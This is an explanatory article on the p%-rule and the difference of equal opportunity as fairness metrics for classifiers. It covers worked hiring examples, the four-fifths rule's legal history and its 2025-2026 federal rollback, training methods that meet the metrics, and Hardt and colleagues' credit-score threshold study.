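# Difference of Equal Opportunity and the p%-Rule: Two Fairness Metrics Used Together

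## What the two metrics are computed from

The p%-rule and the difference of equal opportunity (DEO) measure group fairness in automated yes-or-no decisions. The p%-rule compares how often a classifier selects people from each of two groups, and the DEO compares how often it selects the qualified people in each group. Researchers report them together because a classifier can equalize selection rates by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. The p%-rule cannot detect this, but the DEO can, because qualified people in the second group are selected less often.

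Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) gave that reason in more general terms in *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification*, where they tested a method for training classifiers on biased data. They used both metrics to guard against classifiers that reach equal selection rates but neglect the true labels. The abbreviation DEO can mean something else in other papers. In *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), it stands for difference in equalized odds, which also covers errors on unqualified people, and DEOp stands for the metric that Zhang and colleagues used.

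### Two groups, four outcomes each

A classifier is a rule that takes what an employer, bank or agency knows about a person and returns a prediction, Ŷ, of something the organization does not know. Developers usually fit the rule to past cases. Many classifiers first compute a score and then select everyone above a threshold, but both metrics use the final decision rather than the score, with Ŷ = 1 for people the classifier selects and Ŷ = 0 for people it rejects.

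The true label, Y, is the outcome to be predicted, such as whether an applicant would do the job well or a borrower would repay. Y = 1 here always means the favourable outcome, "qualified" for short, but the convention varies. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, point out that in predicting whether a parolee will commit a new crime, the "positive" label can be the crime, which makes being selected unfavourable. Treating Y as a settled fact about a person is also a simplification. The textbook chapter *Classification* lists it as a major assumption because a prediction can change the outcome. For example, a school that learns a student is likely to drop out may step in and prevent it.

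The protected attribute, A, records which group a person belongs to, for example by sex or race. Computing either metric requires A, but the classifier may not need it as an input. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year without giving them sex as an input. They used sex only to constrain training and audit the results.

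Y and Ŷ each take two values, so every person falls into one of four cells. A confusion matrix is a table of the number of people in each cell. Splitting it by group gives two matrices and eight counts, which Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, call the fairness-confusion tensor. They found that most group fairness definitions in the literature are linear or quadratic functions of these counts, and that demographic parity (equal selection rates) and equal opportunity (equal selection rates among the qualified) are both linear.

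Suppose an employer has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in group 1 and 1,000 in group 0. In group 1, 500 applicants are qualified, compared with 300 in group 0. Classifier A selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified applicants in each group.

| Classifier A | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (true positives, TP) | 400 | 240 |
| Qualified and rejected (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 60 |
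| Unqualified and selected (false positives, FP) | 50 | 70 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 450 | 630 |
| All selected | 450 | 310 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The classifier correctly labels 1,720 of the 2,000 people (the true positives and true negatives of both groups), so its overall accuracy is 86%. Its accuracy is 87% in group 0 and 85% in group 1.

### Five rates

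Dividing one count by another gives five rates per group. They differ mainly in their denominators, which cause most of the confusion about them.

| Rate | Formula | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | qualified ÷ all applicants | 50% | 30% |
| Selection rate (s) | selected ÷ all applicants | 45% | 31% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP ÷ qualified | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ unqualified | 10% | 10% |
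| Precision | TP ÷ selected | 88.9% | 77.4% |

The base rate is a property of the applicants, so it stays the same whatever classifier the employer uses. The other four depend on the classifier's decisions. TPR and precision have the same numerator and are easy to mix up. A qualified applicant has reason to care about the TPR, which is her chance of being selected, while the employer may care more about precision, which is the chance that a person it selected is qualified.

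Classifier A has the same TPR and FPR in both groups, but its selection rates differ by 14 percentage points and its precision by more than 11. Both differences come from the base rates. Group 0 has 700 unqualified applicants and group 1 has 500, so with the same 10% FPR, the classifier selects 70 unqualified people in group 0 and 50 in group 1. Group 0 also has fewer correctly selected people, so its precision is lower.

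### The selection-rate identity

An exact equation ties the selection rate to the base rate, the TPR and the FPR, and most of what one can prove about the two metrics starts from it. Everyone the classifier selects is either qualified or unqualified, so in a group of N people the number selected is TP + FP, and

s = TP/N + FP/N.

Write M for the number of qualified people in the group. The first fraction is then (M/N) × (TP/M), the base rate times the true positive rate. The second is ((N − M)/N) × (FP/(N − M)), the share of unqualified people times the false positive rate. So

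s = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR.

The selection rate is an average of the TPR and the FPR, weighted by the base rate and one minus the base rate. It is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 for group 1 and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 for group 0, as in the table.

The formula doesn't depend on group size, so the example uses equal groups only for convenience. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, derive the same identity from the law of total probability. They illustrate their analysis with a hypothetical bank that screens mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers and 2,000 young ones. A third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young ones repay on time. At one setting, the bank's classifier has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups, so the identity gives selection rates of 43% for the experienced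 workers and 34% for the young ones.

One can also subtract the identity for one group from the identity for the other. Rivas and Frank do this and split the gap in selection rates into three parts:

s₀ − s₁ = π₀(TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (1 − π₀)(FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (π₀ − π₁)(TPR₁ − FPR₁).

The first part comes from unequal treatment of qualified people, the second from unequal treatment of unqualified people, and the third from unequal base rates. For classifier A, the first two parts are zero and the third is (0.3 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.1) = −0.14, which is the whole gap.

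In a small lending example from Garg and colleagues, the gap in selection rates has a more typical mixture of causes. In the orange group, 40 of 60 people would repay a loan, and in the blue group, 20 of 40 would. The model predicts repayment for 36 people in the orange group and is correct for 28, and it predicts repayment for 12 in the blue group and is correct for 8. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, the TPRs 70% and 40%, and the FPRs 40% and 20%. With orange as group 0, the 30-point gap splits into 20 points from the TPRs, 6.7 from the FPRs and 3.3 from the base rates. I would not rely much on the exact shares, since with blue as group 0 the split is 15, 10 and 5. Either way, at least half the gap comes from how the model treats people who would have repaid.

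The identity also means that the selection rate doesn't determine the TPR. With group sizes and the numbers of qualified people fixed, a classifier can change only TP and FP in each group, and the selection rate depends on their sum. Classifier A selects 310 people in group 0, of whom 240 are qualified and 70 are not. Another classifier could select all 300 qualified people and 10 unqualified ones, and a third could select 310 unqualified people. The selection rate is 31% in all three cases, but the TPRs are 80%, 100% and 0%, respectively.

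### Which side of the identity each metric needs

The p%-rule uses only the selection rate of each group. To compute it, an auditor needs a list of decisions and the group each person belongs to, but no information about who was qualified. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) places it among the metrics that require only the predicted outcome. This is a large practical advantage because, as Bargh and colleagues note, reliable labels are often scarce. They say this is one reason Dutch practice relies on comparisons of selection rates. Their examples include an investigation of checks on student grants and the anti-discrimination assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

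The DEO uses only the TPR from the right side. It ignores the FPR, so it would not change if classifier A selected 200 unqualified people in group 0 instead of 70, although that group's selection rate would rise from 31% to 44%. To compute a TPR, an auditor has to know how many people in the group were qualified, including those the classifier rejected.

In hiring and lending, the true labels are often missing for people who were rejected, a problem researchers call selective labels. An employer finds out how the people it hired perform, but not how the others would have performed. If the employer in the example hires everyone classifier A selects, it will eventually see 400 good hires and 50 poor ones from group 1, and 240 good and 70 poor from group 0. It can then compute the selection rates and the precision. But it cannot tell that 100 of the 550 people it rejected from group 1 were qualified,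 so it does not know the total number of qualified people in the group, which is the denominator of the TPR.

Measuring the TPR gap only on people with known labels, meaning those who were accepted, does not help. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that this gap is always zero. Every qualified person in that sample was selected, so the TPR is 400 out of 400 in one group and 240 out of 240 in the other. Both rates would be 100% for any classifier that accepts at least one qualified person from each group.

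Valdrighi and colleagues study the alternative of filling in the missing labels with a second model's predictions. They show that the resulting error depends on how many people the classifier rejects and how inaccurate the second model is for them. Suppose 100 of the 550 rejected people in group 1 are qualified, but the second model marks only 50 as qualified, while its count for group 0 is correct. The measured TPR in group 1 is then 400 out of 450, about 89%, against 80% in group 0. The employer would report a DEO of nearly 9 points for a classifier whose true DEO is zero. The selection rates would stay at 45% and 31%, since they don't depend on the second model's predictions.

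## The p%-rule: comparing how often each group is selected

The p%-rule divides the smaller of two selection rates by the larger. Writing s₀ and s₁ for the selection rates of groups 0 and 1,

p%-rule value = min(s₀/s₁, s₁/s₀).

Researchers usually report the value as a percentage. A value of 100% means equal selection rates, and a classifier customarily passes if its value is at least 80%. Classifier A selects 31% of group 0 and 45% of group 1, so its value is 0.31/0.45 = 68.9%, and it fails.

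The employer could pass by selecting more people from group 0 or fewer from group 1. If it left group 1 alone, it would have to select 360 people from group 0, 50 more than now. If it left group 0 alone, it would have to cut group 1 from 450 to 387. The value is 80% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the employer selected 50 more people or 63 fewer.

A low value can come from a difference in base rates rather than from the classifier. A perfect classifier would select exactly the 300 qualified people in group 0 and the 500 in group 1, and would score 30/50 = 60%, the ratio of the base rates. Classifier A scores higher because it mistakenly selects more unqualified people in group 0 than in group 1, which narrows the gap. Among classifiers with the same TPR and the same FPR in both groups, the value in this example rises from 60% when the FPR is zero to 100% when the FPR equals the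 TPR, at which point the decisions carry no information about who is qualified. With the TPR held at 80%, the FPR would have to rise from 10% to almost 27% before the classifier passed.

### From employment law to machine learning

The 80% threshold comes from US employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, according to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a legal opinion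 from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Lawyers call discrimination through such requirements disparate impact, as opposed to disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination.

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate, federal agencies will generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. Machine learning researchers often cite Biddle's *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005), a handbook for people who design employment tests, as the source for the rule.

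*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) brought the rule into computer science. They defined disparate impact as the protected group's selection rate being 0.8 times the majority group's or less. To test whether any classifier trained on a given data set could have disparate impact, without seeing the classifier, they measured how well a person's group can be guessed from the other data about them.

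Suppose someone guesses that every applicant classifier A selects is in group 1 and every applicant it rejects is in group 0. The guess is wrong for 55% of group 1 and 31% of group 0, so the average error is 43%, compared with 50% for guessing at random. Feldman and colleagues prove that the 80% threshold corresponds to an average error of 1/2 − β/8, where β is the selection rate of the protected group. With β = 0.31, that is 46.1%. The guesser's error is lower, which is equivalent to classifier A failing the four-fifths rule. If nobody can guess the group with an error below the threshold, no classifier that uses the same data can fail. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the test becomes weak when selection is rare. With β = 2%, the threshold is 49.75%, which is very hard to distinguish from random guessing.

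In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) replaced 80 with an adjustable number p and took the smaller of the two possible ratios, which gives the formula above. They also used the rule as a target for training classifiers, whereas the agencies had used it to decide which hiring procedures to examine more closely.

### Why the legal rule is only a screen

Failing the four-fifths rule does not by itself break the law. Title VII contains no numerical threshold, and the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" (quoted in Feldman et al.). The Office of Legal Counsel, drawing on the statute, describes three steps at trial. The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can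 still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The p%-rule applies only to the first step. The perfect classifier in the example scores 60%, but an employer using it would have an excellent defense at the second step, because it selects everyone who can do the job and nobody else. Under the Guidelines, the employer can make this defense with a criterion-related validation study, which uses data to show that the selection procedure predicts job performance. The study compares Ŷ with Y, so the legal procedure starts with selection rates and uses the true labels later. A validation study can miss what the DEO measures, because a selection procedure can predict performance well overall and still reject many qualified members of one group.

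Another reason for caution is that the ratio doesn't show whether a gap could be due to chance, which depends partly on the number of applicants. Classifier A's gap of 14 points, with 1,000 applicants in each group, is more than six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If an employer had 20 applicants in each group and selected nine from one and six from the other, the ratio would be 66.7%, slightly worse than classifier A's, but the gap would be only about one standard error. A ratio near 100% can also accompany a statistically significant gap. With 50,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 48%, the ratio is 96%, and the gap is again more than six standard errors.

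Under the Guidelines, agencies may disregard a failure that rests on small numbers, and they may find adverse impact even when the ratio is above 80% if the difference is statistically and practically significant. Machine learning researchers dropped most of these provisions when they adopted the rule. Feldman and colleagues state in a footnote that their definition ignores statistical significance, although some legal scholars had argued for including it.

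### Legal standing in late 2026

Since April 2025, the US government has been rolling back federal rules on disparate impact. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025). In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. In March 2026, the Labor Department sent the White House a rule cutting back its own anti-discrimination regulations, according to Bloomberg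 Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026).

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in an opinion that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability based on unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent. Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department gave aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores as examples of practices employers can use on this basis.

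The opinion's main argument is that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, feared a disparate-impact claim, so it discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination because the department lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

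In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine. She argues that it tests whether a screening device measures what the job requires, and that this matters more now that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons nobody can explain. Much of this disagreement depends on what employers do after they fail the screen. If they can justify a good procedure at reasonable cost, a low ratio leads to an inspection. If justifying it is very expensive, adjusting the selection rates is cheaper, and the screen becomes a quota in practice. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 items of documentation that the Guidelines treat as essential for a criterion-related study. This is some evidence for the second possibility, although it doesn't show how many employers responded by changing their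 selections.

Agencies have acted on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, removed the Guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement that selection procedures be job related. The change took effect on July 31, according to the law firm NT Lakis' summary, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC has voted to rescind its separate guidance on affirmative action, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. Representative Bobby Scott, a Democrat, wrote in a letter to the EEOC's chair that the commission had decided to stop enforcing the ban on disparate impact altogether.

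The EEOC also plans to rescind its portion of the Uniform Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and leave other agencies' use of the Guidelines unchanged. By October, the EEOC had sent the proposal to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

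None of this repeals Title VII. Congress wrote the three-step test into the statute in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it, although courts may adopt the Justice Department's narrower reading. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can be evidence of intentional discrimination. The four-fifths threshold has weaker legal standing than the three-step test because it comes from the Guidelines, not the statute. An engineer who trains a classifier to reach 80% in late 2026 is following a convention, and meeting it does not guarantee that the classifier will survive a legal challenge.

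### Training a classifier to meet the rule

Even with a target chosen, it is hard to train a classifier on the ratio directly. Zafar and colleagues worked with classifiers that draw a boundary through the data and select everyone on one side, such as logistic regression. Training adjusts the boundary's weights, θ, to minimize a loss function, L(θ), which measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. For these classifiers, this minimization problem is convex, meaning that any locally best solution is also the best overall, so standard software solves it reliably.

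The p%-rule value is not a convex function of the weights, so adding it as a constraint would make the training problem non-convex. The value also changes in jumps. If a small shift in the decision boundary moves nobody across it, the selection rates stay the same, and the training algorithm gets no indication of which direction would help.

Zafar and colleagues therefore constrained a substitute, the covariance between the protected attribute and the signed distance from the boundary. The signed distance, d(xᵢ), is positive for people the classifier selects and negative for people it rejects, and it is larger the further a person is from the boundary. Write aᵢ for person i's protected attribute (0 or 1), ā for its average and N for the number of people. The training problem is then to minimize L(θ) subject to

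−c ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā) d(xᵢ) ≤ c.

For a linear classifier, d(xᵢ) is a weighted sum of the person's features, so the covariance is linear in the weights and the problem remains convex. Zafar and colleagues wanted to avoid disparate treatment as well as disparate impact, so their classifier needs the protected attribute only during training.

With two groups, the covariance equals q(1 − q) times the difference between the groups' average distances, where q is the share of people in group 1. With groups of equal size, this is a quarter of the difference. The constraint therefore keeps the average distances close together, but this doesn't guarantee that the groups have similar shares of people above zero, which is what the p%-rule compares. Suppose each group has five people. In group 1, four people are at +1 and one is at −4. In group 0, four are at −1 and one is at +4. Both averages are zero,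 so the covariance is zero and the constraint holds for any c. But the classifier selects 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, a p%-rule value of 25%.

Equal selection rates don't guarantee a covariance near zero either, since a classifier can select half of each group while placing the selected members of group 1 much further from the boundary. Zafar and colleagues incorrectly write that a classifier with equal selection rates will have a covariance of approximately zero on a large training set. They do acknowledge that they observed the link between a smaller covariance and a higher p%-rule value only in experiments.

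The tolerance, c, controls the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. If c is at least as large as the covariance of the unconstrained classifier, the constraint has no effect. As c falls toward zero, the average distances have to move closer together, the p%-rule value tends to rise, and the loss increases or stays the same. Because the problem is convex, each solution has the lowest possible loss for its tolerance.

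However, no formula converts c into a value of p, so a developer who wants 80% has to train with several tolerances and measure the result each time. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor reduces the covariance without changing any decision, although it usually worsens the loss because the predicted probabilities become less confident. Some of the reduction in covariance at a given c can therefore come from less confident predictions rather than different decisions.

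Zafar and colleagues tested the method on two data sets. Adult has 45,222 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute. Bank has 41,188 clients, and the task is to predict who will subscribe to a term deposit, with age (25 to 60, or outside that range) as the protected attribute. On the training data, lower covariance went with higher p%-rule values, and zero covariance corresponded to 100%. On test data, the method did slightly better on Adult and slightly worse on Bank than an earlier method that adds a fairness penalty to logistic regression and needs the protected attribute to make its predictions. Another method, which resamples the training data, never reached a p%-rule value of 80%.

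The classifiers reached equal rates in different ways on the two data sets. On Adult, they selected more women and fewer men. On Bank, their only change was to reject people from the non-protected group whom the ordinary classifier had selected, because this reduced accuracy less. Zafar and colleagues considered this a problem for a bank, which wants to find subscribers and not lose them.

They also reversed the problem, so that training minimizes the size of the covariance subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ)L(θ*), where θ* are the weights of the ordinary classifier and γ is the proportional increase in loss that the developer will accept. With γ = 0.05, for example, the loss may rise by up to 5%. This follows the business-necessity defense, which lets an employer keep only as much disparate impact as it needs. A stricter variant also prevented the classifier from rejecting anyone in the non-protected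 group whom the ordinary classifier had selected. It had to reach parity by selecting more people from both groups, and it was less accurate at the same p%-rule value.

### Ratios and differences

The p%-rule takes the ratio of the groups' selection rates, but one could also subtract them. The choice matters a lot when the rates are low.

| Selection rates | Gap | p%-rule value | Same ratio for rejection rates |
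|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 50% | 99.0% |
| 51% and 50% | 1 point | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 45% and 31% (classifier A) | 14 points | 68.9% | 79.7% |
| 90% and 60% | 30 points | 66.7% | 25% |

With selection rates of 2% and 1%, people in one group are twice as likely to be selected, which is easy to miss if one looks only at the one-point gap. But if each group has 1,000 applicants, the difference is only ten people, and selecting six more from the second group would be enough to pass. The last column shows a less obvious weakness of the ratio, which is that it depends on whether one counts selections or rejections, while the gap doesn't. When most applicants get the job, the ratio of rejection rates can be alarming even though the ratio of selection rates looks moderate.

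The ratio is also uninformative when a selection rate is zero. If the classifier selects nobody, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. If it selects one person from group 1 and nobody from group 0, that single decision makes the ratio 0%, the worst possible score.

Taking the minimum also hides which group is at a disadvantage. Classifier A would still score 68.9% if the groups were swapped. Feldman and colleagues' version always puts the protected group's rate in the numerator, so it shows which group has the lower rate. But if group 1 were the protected group, the ratio would be 145%, and their definition would not flag the lower rate in group 0. Reporting both selection rates next to the ratio takes little effort and makes the disadvantaged group clear in either case.

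Yeh, Metevier and colleagues systematically compared ratios and differences in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, a paper for the 2024 FAccT conference on fairness in computing. They asked five teams that had written earlier FAccT papers why they had trained with differences, and all five had simply followed previous work.

One minus the ratio of the selection rates equals the gap between them divided by the larger rate. For classifier A, 1 − 0.689 = 0.14/0.45 = 0.311. Since the larger rate is at most 1, the ratio falls short of 1 by at least as much as the gap. A p%-rule value of 80% therefore guarantees a gap of no more than 20 points, but a small gap does not guarantee a high ratio if the rates can be close to zero. If both rates lie between 40% and 70%, a gap of 10 points means a ratio between 80% and about 86%. If they lie between 1% and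 41%, the same gap allows any ratio from about 9% to 76%.

Yeh and colleagues then drew the weights of 1.5 million logistic regression models at random for each setting and measured both the ratio and the difference. They used two data sets: COMPAS, for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with race as the protected attribute, and LIAR, for detecting lies in political statements, with the speaker's party as the protected attribute. The ratio and the difference were almost interchangeable for overall accuracy, which stayed between about 0.3 and 0.7, but not for false positive and false negative rates, which ranged from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed the protected attribute and closely related features from the inputs, the differences became small without any fairness training, but the ratios still ranged over the whole scale. Models could therefore satisfy a limit on the difference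 while treating the groups very unequally in relative terms.

Because nobody would deploy a random model, Yeh and colleagues also trained models for both accuracy and fairness. When they added a simple penalty to the loss, training on the ratio and training on the difference gave nearly the same relationship between the two metrics. When they used an algorithm that guarantees a fairness limit with high confidence, the results diverged on COMPAS. For false negative rates, models trained on the difference had widely varying ratios, while those trained on the ratio stayed close to a line. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless there is a reason to prefer the difference in a particular application, and they advise anyone who trains on the difference to report both.

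The algebra also applies to selection rates, but the experiments didn't include them, and the p%-rule's advantage over a simple gap depends on how selective the decision is. The recommendation also depends on which rate is used. If two groups have true positive rates of 99% and 98%, their false negative rates are 1% and 2%. Both pairs describe the same decisions about the same qualified people, and both have a gap of one percentage point, but the ratio is 99% for the true positive rates and 50% for the false negative rates.

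## Difference of equal opportunity: comparing how often qualified people are selected

The DEO is a difference rather than a ratio, and it compares true positive rates rather than selection rates:

DEO = |TPR₁ − TPR₀|.

Zhang and colleagues write each TPR as P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1), the probability that the classifier selects a person from group a whose true label is positive. The DEO is 0 when qualified people have the same chance of selection in both groups. It is 1 when the classifier selects every qualified person in one group and none in the other.

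Classifier A's TPR is 80% in both groups, so its DEO is 0. A variant that selects only 180 of group 0's 300 qualified applicants, but otherwise makes the same decisions, has a TPR of 60% in group 0 and a DEO of 0.20. Its p%-rule value is also lower, at 55.6% instead of 68.9%, because it selects 60 fewer people from group 0.

*Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, defines the DEO using false negative rates, the shares of qualified people in each group whom the classifier rejects. This gives the same number because the true positive and false negative rates in each group add up to 100%. For the variant, the false negative rates are 20% and 40%, so the gap is again 20 points.

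The DEO is usually noisier than the p%-rule because it depends only on qualified people. If the employer had 20 applicants in each group instead of 1,000, with the same base rates, group 0 would have six qualified applicants. Changing the decision for one of them would change the group's TPR by almost 17 percentage points but its selection rate by only five.

### What the rate conditions on

The condition is easy to misstate. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini et al., 2020) describes equal opportunity as requiring the same "probability of getting a true positive" in both groups, although the accompanying formula correctly conditions on y = 1. Taken literally, the probability of a true positive is TP divided by all applicants. For classifier A, that is 40% in group 1 and 24% in group 0, and the 16-point gap comes entirely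 from the groups' different base rates.

The right denominator is the number of actual positives. If it were the number of true positives, the rate would always be 100%, because the classifier selected all of them.

Padh and colleagues also leave out the absolute value. Their DEO can be negative, and its sign shows which group is worse off.

### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

The condition behind the metric comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). The paper also defines a stricter condition, equalized odds, under which the prediction may depend on the group only through the true label. For yes-or-no decisions, this means equal TPRs and equal FPRs. Equal opportunity requires only equal TPRs. In the paper's lending example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting it in either group, but there is no requirement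 for people who would default. Because equal opportunity is the weaker condition, it usually costs the lender less.

A perfect classifier meets both conditions whatever the base rates are, because its TPR is 100% and its FPR is 0% in each group. It can still fail the p%-rule, as in the running example, which was one of the main reasons Hardt and colleagues rejected demographic parity. Their condition becomes easier to meet as a classifier becomes more accurate, if the recorded labels are reliable. But a DEO of 0 doesn't imply accuracy, since a classifier that selects everyone or nobody also has a DEO of 0.

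### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to achieve equal opportunity with an existing score, without retraining the model. Within each group, each threshold on the score produces one FPR and one TPR. Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives that group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

Suppose the employer's classifier is a test score with a threshold of 60, and the score predicts performance less well in group 0:

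| Threshold | Group 1 TPR | Group 1 FPR | Group 0 TPR | Group 0 FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60% | 4% | 40% | 4% |
| 60 | 80% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 50 | 90% | 25% | 80% | 20% |

The row for 60 is the variant with a DEO of 0.20. The construction then has four steps.

1. Draw both ROC curves, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. At a threshold of 60, group 0's point lies directly below group 1's, because the FPRs are equal and the TPRs are not.
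2. Pick a target TPR and draw a horizontal line at that height. At 80%, the line meets group 1's curve at the threshold of 60 and group 0's curve at the threshold of 50.
3. Use those two thresholds. The DEO is now 0, while the FPRs are 10% and 20%.
4. Work out what this costs, repeat for other target TPRs, and keep the cheapest. Hardt and colleagues show that the cost is a convex function of the target, so a simple search finds the minimum.

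If the employer gains one unit from each good hire and loses one from each poor hire, it earns 460 units with a single threshold of 60. With a target of 80%, it earns 450, because it adds 60 good hires and 70 poor ones from group 0. With a target of 60%, which uses thresholds of 70 for group 1 and 60 for group 0, it earns 390. The employer therefore does better by lowering the threshold for group 0 than by raising it for group 1.

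Equalized odds is harder to reach because both groups also need the same FPR, so they must be at the same point in the plot. The two curves may meet only at the corners, where the classifier selects nobody or everybody. An equalized-odds classifier is therefore limited by the group the score predicts worst. Here that is group 0, whose curve lies below group 1's, so the employer has to bring group 1 down to a point that group 0 can reach. The best such point in the table is a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%. In group 1, the employer would have to select 100 unqualified people instead of 50 without gaining any qualified ones, and its total would fall to 400. It would reach this point in group 1 with two thresholds, selecting everyone above the higher one, nobody below the lower one, and a random share of the people in between.

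Without the score, the employer would have only the yes-or-no decisions, and it could equalize the TPRs only by changing some of them at random. Selecting a random half of the rejected applicants in group 0 would raise that group's TPR to 80%, but it would also raise the FPR from 10% to 55%. The employer would lose less by rejecting a random quarter of the people selected in group 1. That would lower group 1's TPR to 60% and bring the DEO to 0 without helping anyone in group 0.

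The method needs only the joint distribution of score, group and outcome, not the features behind the score. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is close to the best possible one, the adjusted classifier is close to the best classifier that satisfies the condition. They recommend the method only when an organization can no longer improve its data and features. Its main practical drawback is that the organization must know each person's group when it makes the decision. Zafar and colleagues designed their training method to avoid this requirement.

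### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested the conditions on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, divided into Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic groups. They defined default as failing to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They modelled a lender that profits from lending to people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponds to the customary cutoff score of 620 for prime loans. For this lender, a wrongly approved loan costs about 4.6 times as much as a wrongly refused one.

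| Lending rule | How the lender sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | The most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Same approval rate for non-defaulters in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Same approval rates for non-defaulters and for defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Same approval rate in every group | 69.8% |

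Equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost and less than half of what equalized odds cost. The scores predicted default most accurately for white people, and equalized odds prevented the lender from using that extra accuracy.

With the race-blind threshold, Black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than other non-defaulters. Demographic parity reversed this gap, so in Hardt and colleagues' example, a classifier with equal selection rates still treated creditworthy people unequally.

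The profit shares come from a model of one lender and depend on its assumed costs. The definition of default also affects the results. At a score of 620, about 18% of people defaulted on at least one account, but only about 2% would default on a given new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it made the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity easier to see, so the table probably overstates that difference for ordinary lending.

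### Where the name comes from, and its other meaning

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues for the DEO, but that paper defines a condition that a classifier either meets or fails. The name "difference of EO (DEO)", for the size of the violation, comes from *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, a 2018 NeurIPS paper by Donini, Oneto and colleagues.

Donini and colleagues wanted to train classifiers with a limit on the DEO, which is a non-convex problem, like training on the p%-rule. They therefore replaced each person's decision with the underlying score, so that the constraint compares the average scores of qualified people in the two groups. For a linear classifier, requiring a gap of zero amounts to a simple change to the data before training that leaves it with one fewer feature. Equal average scores don't guarantee equal TPRs, but Donini and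 colleagues prove a limit on how far the true DEO can exceed the gap in average scores, and a developer can measure that limit on the data.

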